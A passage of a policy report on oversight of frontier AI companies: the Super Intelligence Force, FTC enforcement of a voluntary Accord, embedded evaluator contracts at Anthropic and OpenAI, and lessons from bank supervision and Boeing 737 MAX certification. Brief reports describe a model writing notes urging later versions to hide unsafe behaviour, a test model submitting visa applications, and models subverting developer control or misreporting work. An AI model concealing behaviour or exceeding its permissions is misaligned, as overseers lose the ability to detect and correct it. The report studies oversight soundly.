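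There is a decent argument for starting without a statute. Accountants had agreed on how to count revenue decades before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, but nobody has yet settled what an adequate control on an AI agent looks like. A law passed today might punish companies for breaching standards that turn out to be useless. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But a public inspector of auditors doesn't need finished standards to be useful. It could begin by checking whether auditors saw what they asked to see, and whether their reports to the board matched their findings.

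### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

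Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson and Michael are vice chairs. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. In an interview cited in El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he pointed to how financial regulators had developed risk models with the industry. Those regulators, however, could compel banks to cooperate.

The Force can't do that, because Trump created it by announcement and Congress has given it no powers. It cannot inspect a company, fine it or stop a release on its own authority. El Cronista observed soon after the announcement that nothing published gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Its members have powers in their own agencies, and any real pressure on a company would have to come from those powers.

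The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

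The 120 days end on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' second deadline. The Force will therefore make its recommendations with very little evidence of how the Accord works in practice. It will know which companies hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditors found.

The Force has also taken a harder tone than the Accord. In the week of that meeting, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. But companies can't look up how many days count as a delay or what happens if they are late.

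### The FTC chairman's two roles

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, is investigating several of the companies that signed the Accord. It disclosed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the signing, but had begun it weeks earlier. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an inquiry into potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and predicts that the agency will compel documents and testimony from executives. AI Central reports that the agency also plans to demand testimony from METR.

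So Ferguson helps lead a group that wants the companies' cooperation and also runs an agency that may sue them. This has some advantages. He can tell the other leaders what the law already allows, and companies may take the Force more seriously because one of its leaders has legal power.

But each role makes the other harder to do well. Michael's warning system works only if companies report their accidents quickly and candidly, and their lawyers will hesitate to allow that if a vice chair of the Force could use the reports in a lawsuit. The Force also has a stake in the Accord's success. If the FTC found that a signatory had ignored its promises, the finding would embarrass the White House as well as the company. Ferguson might bring the case anyway, even though it would hurt a project he helps lead.

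He has also warned publicly that the companies may be using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, a "moat" around their business. That may be true, but it is awkward for the head of an investigation to have said so before finishing it.

The overlap would matter less if the FTC were largely independent of the president. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, told ABC News that Ferguson has said plainly that only Trump decides what the FTC does (Formosa Deportiva, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*). Khan politically opposes the administration and thinks poorly of the investigation, so she may be describing his view uncharitably. But if her account is roughly right, a company that wants the investigation dropped has a reason to please the White House.

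A simple precaution would be to keep Ferguson out of the Force's dealings with companies under investigation. Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the Accord, which partly achieves this. A written rule would do more, and companies would know from it which of their disclosures the FTC can see.

### Can the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

One argument for the Accord is that its commitments may be enforceable even though signing was voluntary. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, argues that because the companies made their commitments in public, the FTC could punish those that break them. A company that signs and then misleads people about what it is doing may be breaking existing law.

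To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It should be easy enough to show that outside review matters to customers, since a hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records would want to know whether an outsider had checked the agent's controls.

The wording is more of a problem because, as AI Central notes, the Accord uses "should" throughout, and a statement about what companies should do is hard to prove false. Near the end, though, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is much closer to a promise. The December deadlines also help. The FTC has a straightforward case if a company announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it hasn't, but a far harder one if the company hires a weak auditor, gets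 a clean report, and calls its controls "robust". Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide what counts as robust.

A company can also avoid a deception claim by openly changing its promise. Anthropic, for example, publicly dropped its pledge to pause, and customers who can read the new policy would find it hard to claim that the old one still deceives them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, so they have no promise under it to break.

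Even a successful case would be slow, and frontier developers replace their best models within months. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company then violates it. The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and the $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order came in 2019.

Many members of Congress would rather have binding rules. Two weeks before the signing, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's press release *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) called for House action on AI. On the day of the signing, Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of a bill for mandatory standards, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role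 as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports. When reporters asked Trump why the executives deserved that trust, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

Schatz's objection holds despite Cato's argument. The threat of an FTC case gives a company a reason to describe its controls honestly, but much less reason to make them strong, since a company with weak controls and modest claims deceives nobody. Cato would reply that rigid rules have costs too, and that companies can adapt a voluntary scheme faster than Congress can amend a statute. That is a fair point about the details of testing, but it is less persuasive about basics such as who chooses the auditor, which need not change with each new model.

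Cato also worries about the opposite danger, that the government will be too free to punish companies. The Accord sets no limits on sanctions, and Cato fears that officials could use export controls to keep a company's models off the market, as it says they did with Anthropic's. Vague promises make this easier, because almost any company has fallen short of "robust" in some way, and officials can choose which one to pursue. Before the first audits, the FTC could reduce both problems by publishing examples of what it would and would not treat as a broken promise.

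## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Each signatory of the Accord must bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying its new embedded evaluators support that commitment. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have made seven arrangements under this name since September 2026, though few fully fit the definition.

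### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly helped OpenAI in three ways, which the company described in November 2025. Some measured the model's dangerous abilities, some reviewed the company's methods for judging risk, and some were experts who tried the model on real tasks from their fields.

A tester who gets only a finished model can't see how it came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes to later versions of itself, advising them to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator could find those notes in the training records, but tests of the released model would reveal the behaviour only if it happened to recur. Apollo Research worries about more serious cases, such as a model that starts running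 itself inside the company without permission or corrupts the training of its successor.

In early 2026 METR tried reviewing companies rather than models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI inside the company. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of any launch. But the developers still had to approve any non-public information METR published, and METR's staff still had access only at the developers' invitation.

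### From the pledge to the contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to put the idea into practice in an essay on 12 September 2026, in which he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, giving evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic named its first partner within a week. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, which includes trying to make Claude misbehave. On 22 September, OpenAI published what it wants from outside evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas and seven principles, including one that gives the developer time to fix what an evaluator finds before the evaluator publishes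 it.

The details took longer to settle. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open. OpenAI signed with its four evaluators on 16 November.

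Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes much of OpenAI's terms, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds who gets paid.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Team and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Six people; length not reported | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
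| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Size not reported; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | "Comparable to an employee's" in the announcement; narrower than METR's so far | Narrower than METR's so far |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; employees OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, including evidence |
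| METR at OpenAI | METR, though it may accept free computing or model use | Not reported | Samples and records from one large training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, on the same terms as METR | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI's own alignment tests, their results and selected models | Nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
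| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Training runs, through Goodfire's software for analysing what happens inside a model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The press hasn't reported who can end these agreements early, or on what grounds. The short terms give OpenAI much of the power to end the work anyway, because Apollo will need a new agreement after four months and Transluce after six weeks. An evaluator that hopes for a second agreement has a reason to be tactful during the first, as METR admitted it had been when it wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

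METR appears twice in the table, on very different terms. At Anthropic, its six people have desks and company laptops, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, METR gets one training run, though it can choose what to look for in it. METR is equally competent and trustworthy in both places, so the difference comes from how much each developer was willing to allow. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR does. To limit leaks, Anthropic also keeps the embedded team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

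Anthropic has divided evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. That is a reasonable way to build trust, but an evaluator in the lowest tier knows that its promotion depends on the company it is reviewing.

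### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo is checking four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting their developers' control, that hard tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk, or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data is unfavourable. But the three grounds are broad, and much unfavourable data about a frontier model would also be valuable to a competitor.

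OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not just because the finding looks bad. Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the missing evidence affects it. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo found signs of subversion in two training runs without seeing any of the evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

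Stricter rules cover conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team switched off part of the monitoring for a weekend to save computing power. Apollo cannot publish this on his word alone, but it can search the monitoring logs and report the gap if it finds it there. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the company stands behind. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

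This rule makes sense because employees can be wrong, and office gossip shouldn't be published as a finding. But OpenAI can learn from the request for an attestation that somebody mentioned that weekend, and it knows whom it approved for interviews, so the engineer may decide to say nothing.

Apollo's right to report OpenAI's refusals is most informative to the public when OpenAI confirms nearly everything it safely can, because frequent refusals for trivial reasons make each one easier to dismiss. As a hypothetical example, suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 100 statements, 10 of which reveal a serious problem, and OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. It would decline 8 serious statements and 18 harmless ones, so a refusal would raise the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 8/26, or about 31%. If OpenAI declined only 5% of the harmless statements,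 the chance would be 8/12.5, or 64%.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among them, so some signatories were setting terms for their own trade. The letter asks developers to

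- use evaluators that are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control;
- embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints;
- let them publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the board;
- protect them from retaliation, with funding that survives an unflattering report;
- give them the access of highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

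The independence condition bars developers from owning or governing the evaluator, paying it according to its findings, or having "other significant commercial business" with it. Accenture seems to fail the last requirement. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses, with a dedicated business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

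Accenture depends less on Anthropic than a small nonprofit with one big client would. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, less than half a percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The deal is non-exclusive, and Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

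But the fees matter less here than Accenture's Claude sales. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude often misreports its own work, their report would reach clients while Accenture's consultants were recommending Claude to them. Accenture could keep the evaluators apart from the consultants and base their pay on something other than Claude sales. But the same executives would still run both businesses and have reasons to protect those sales, much as Arthur Andersen's partners had reasons to protect their consulting work when they audited Enron.

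Accenture also fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirements. According to Clubic, these include owning no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic partly concedes this. It says it will fund Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Goodfire is also a doubtful case. OpenAI pays it, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence of mind, but the work is closer to engineering help than to safety review because it doesn't end in a judgment on whether the risks are acceptable.

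OpenAI does rather well on giving evaluators access to its board. Infobae reports that its Safety and Security Committee will have the full reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. This could be the most useful term in the agreements. The committee can halt a release but has little visible staff of its own, and the evaluators give it a source of information that doesn't pass through management.

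METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the letter's standard, but it excludes model architecture, which the letter's exceptions don't cover. OpenAI's terms are much further from the standard. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce accepted six weeks of access to selected material. Holding out for better terms might have meant getting no access, because an evaluator has little bargaining power when the developer can pick another one.

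### OpenAI's terms and the promise of employee-like access

Critics quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

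These limits matter because many safety failures come from people's poor judgment. In June, responders advised that the hacking test did not have to be stopped. Evidence of that advice would have been in messages and meetings, which an evaluator studying one training run would have had no reason to look at. Thezvi similarly complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce's work planned for 2027 would partly fill that gap by examining how test results inform release decisions.

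Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI says its work with METR is less expansive than METR had proposed. METR thinks good access includes training code and the company's simulation tools, roughly what an employee studying the same questions would have.

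OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Much of this is fair for a first attempt, and the company has good reasons to worry about outsiders taking its methods to competitors. But the agreements don't provide what Altman called "employee-like access".

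Even with more access, a small team can review only so much. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, who says six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave something unread. METR had this problem with the Hugging Face records. Its investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

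### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety at the start of October: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

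OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

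Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the same information, and dismissed employees have an obvious interest in an explanation that makes them look good. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. An OpenAI engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR, and who doesn't know which rule he broke, will be careful in interviews with Apollo. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were already discouraging people from speaking openly.

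A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. It would also help to let someone outside management, perhaps the Safety and Security Committee, review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. The letter's protection from retaliation covers only evaluators, although an employee who talks to them is much easier to punish.

### Money and shared background

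METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face report. Apollo Research does take payment from OpenAI for its current work. It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, but the rule covers employees' shares and not the organisation's own income.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence on other grounds, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A broader version of this charge is that evaluators and the safety teams they evaluate read the same papers, worry about the same dangers and move between the same employers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI on several of the questions it is now assessing.

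Some of this is unavoidable, because few people know how to test a frontier model for hidden aims. It could still bias reviews, because evaluators might go easy on people they like, or look hard for the dangers that interest their circle and miss others.

Some evidence counts against the first worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator, so the harsh review evidently didn't end their relationship.

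The second worry is better founded. All four of OpenAI's agreements concern whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. These questions are important, but four teams studying variations of them will find fewer kinds of problem than four teams with different interests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. The letter's call for differing viewpoints addresses the same problem, though a developer that chooses its own evaluators may not try hard to find people who think differently.

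### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined what happens after outsiders report a problem. The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They kept the 211 that reported something bad about an identifiable model or developer and might count as a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

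Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company publicly connected it to the finding. Developers often fix things without explaining why, and some fixes would help an attacker if the company described them. So the 25 documented responses, 14% of the 179, are a minimum. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154, the true rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real figure is nearer 14% or 57%, which is itself a fair complaint about the present system. (Stephen Casper, the study's first-named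 author, also signed the Evaluator Forum's letter.)

This is the closest thing to a measurement of the last link in the three-link model, the chance that a decision-maker acts on a reported problem. For the hypothetical government laboratory with good access, replacing 0.5 with 0.14 for that link cuts the product from 0.315 to about 0.09.

Embedded evaluators might do better than the organisations in the study because they can find problems before a model is finished and they work near the people who can fix them. But the published parts of the new agreements mostly concern what evaluators may see and say. The study recommends formal rules for what happens after a finding, including a duty to respond and a later check that the fix worked, as in industries such as food and finance. A contract could include both without a new law. For instance, OpenAI could promise to answer each of Apollo's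 findings in writing within 30 days.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it with bank supervision, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets in time. Krell thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.

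The difference in legal power is larger still, because METR has none of the powers over Anthropic that federal examiners and their agencies have over banks in the United States. Examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, whether or not the bank consents. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

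Bank supervision is also funded differently. Banks pay for much of it through compulsory fees to agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A bank can't reduce its fee by complaining about a strict examiner. This suggests that industry funding is tolerable if a company can neither withhold the money nor choose who receives it. Anthropic's idea of pooled funding would achieve roughly that.

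Embedded evaluators have more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who keep most of their findings confidential. METR, for example, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. But without an examiner's power to issue orders and penalties, evaluators have little besides publicity to make a company act. Redactions are therefore more damaging in AI than secrecy is in banking, because they weaken the main pressure an evaluator can apply.

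Supervisors with legal power may not use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Those examiners could have pressed for formal orders much earlier. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI who met similar reluctance to fix problems could publish a critical report, if their agreement allowed it, and hope that customers, the board or a regulator read it.

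## Earlier experience: aircraft certification and nuclear licensing

American aviation regulators go further than bank supervisors by letting a company's own employees make safety findings on the government's behalf. Critics blame this arrangement, called delegated certification, for two air crashes. Congress took nearly the opposite approach to nuclear power, creating a commission meant to be independent of both the industry and the president. Critics blame that approach for a shortage of reactors.

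### Boeing engineers working for the government

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify its design. The manufacturer shows that each part of the design meets the FAA's standards, and a person acting for the FAA confirms this. For most parts of a Boeing aircraft, that person is a Boeing employee.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA and Boeing divided the work of certifying the MAX, an updated version of a jet first certified in 1967. The FAA decided which tasks to keep. It was supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate routine tasks to Boeing. Boeing's designers then tested each system and documented how it complied. For a delegated task, another Boeing engineer, called an authorized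 representative, checked this work and approved it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA reviewed the representatives' findings, concentrating on the riskier items, and issued the certificate.

Boeing chose, paid and supervised these representatives. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually and give each a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, it authorised the company as a whole instead, and Boeing then appointed about 1,500 representatives itself. Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists a stream of inquiries. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or one for every 62 representatives. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they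 didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

The FAA also delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91.

Heavy delegation can't fully explain what followed, however. Draft slides by consultants, published by the FAA (2023), appear to show Boeing's share of certification work rising from 39% to 82% under the newer programme, but they also show the engine maker GE at 98% and the electronics supplier Honeywell at 100%. Manufacturers told the consultants that the newer programme was stricter than the old one and focused more on process than on risk. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because manufacturers know their own products best. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year.

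### How MCAS passed through certification

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which airlines would have had to pay for. A conspicuous new control system put that goal at risk. The committee's records show that little of what people at Boeing knew about MCAS reached the FAA.

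| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and calls the result catastrophic | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of this told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative concurs | Officials give MCAS no special attention |
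| December 2015 | A representative asks whether failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS | No sign that the FAA heard of the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version | Officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual don't know about the change |
| June 2016 | A representative asks whether pilots could cope with repeated activation | Nobody passes on the concern |

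The simulator result mattered because federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds, which is fast enough to correct a false activation. If pilots need ten seconds, one broken sensor can bring down the aircraft. Boeing kept its assumption about pilots' response time and never classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn closer FAA attention.

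According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the reason for the wording was that emphasising that MCAS was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that it never hid MCAS, and that its employees repeatedly told the FAA about it by name and called it new. Both accounts can be true. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA was partly aware of MCAS, but that the information reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the system might do.

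On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off the flight-control software MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing revised the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

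Boeing's representatives had asked about both fatal weaknesses more than two years before the first crash. They were good at finding problems but did not report these to the FAA. The committee concedes that not all of these omissions broke a rule. A representative had to judge whether a design met the standards, but had no specific duty to tell the FAA about a concern once colleagues had explained it away.

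### Undue pressure and the committee's findings

More than 520 of Boeing's representatives took part in a company survey in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In response to another question, 29% said they were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized instead that 97% understood how to report it.

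About two thirds of the representatives didn't take part in the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if none of the nonrespondents had ever felt pressure, the 200 or so representatives who reported it would make up about 14% of the 1,500, which is a large share when their job is to say no to their employer.

The committee blamed the crashes on faulty design assumptions, production pressure, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and poor oversight by the FAA, which it considered captured. It also found that moving a decision to the government didn't always protect it, since FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions,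 though only a quarter of the safety staff replied.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, a nonpartisan audit supports much of it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is arguably worse than a finding of cheating, because better enforcement of the same process would not have helped.

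### What Congress changed in 2020

Senator Cantwell's office (2020) called in August for a return to the older system, in which the FAA oversaw each engineer directly. The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law that December, gave the FAA more control over the representatives but left them on the manufacturers' payrolls.

The FAA must now approve or reject each candidate for representative. The U.S. Code allows a company with adequate safeguards to put a candidate to work for up to 30 days while the FAA decides. Under the Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a representative's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service, interference includes undue pressure and assigning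 representatives work unrelated to certification. Congress also removed a provision, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, that had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists new FAA safety advisers meant to improve communication with the representatives.

Personal penalties for supervisors may work better than fines on the company. *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* (Werfelman, 2020) reports that the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over undue pressure at a Boeing plant in South Carolina. Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018, or about $1.25 million every half hour.

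Later reviews continued to raise concerns about the independence of Boeing's representatives. The inspector general's February 2021 audit concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure that they were "adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That summer, 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA interviewed cited conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día (2021). In a letter reported by Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA told Boeing that the company's culture appeared to hinder representatives from communicating openly with the agency.

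An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through decisions on salaries and furloughs. Another survey, which Boeing commissioned, found that 24.1% of respondents had some concern about retaliation, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* says the number of concerns appeared to be falling. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the drop from 39% to 35% to 24% doesn't establish a trend. But a sizeable minority still worried about retaliation by the people who set their pay, and the Act had not changed who those people were.

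The FAA can take back work it has delegated, a power that an outside evaluator at an AI company lacks. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and restored part of that authority in September 2025.

### One agency with two jobs

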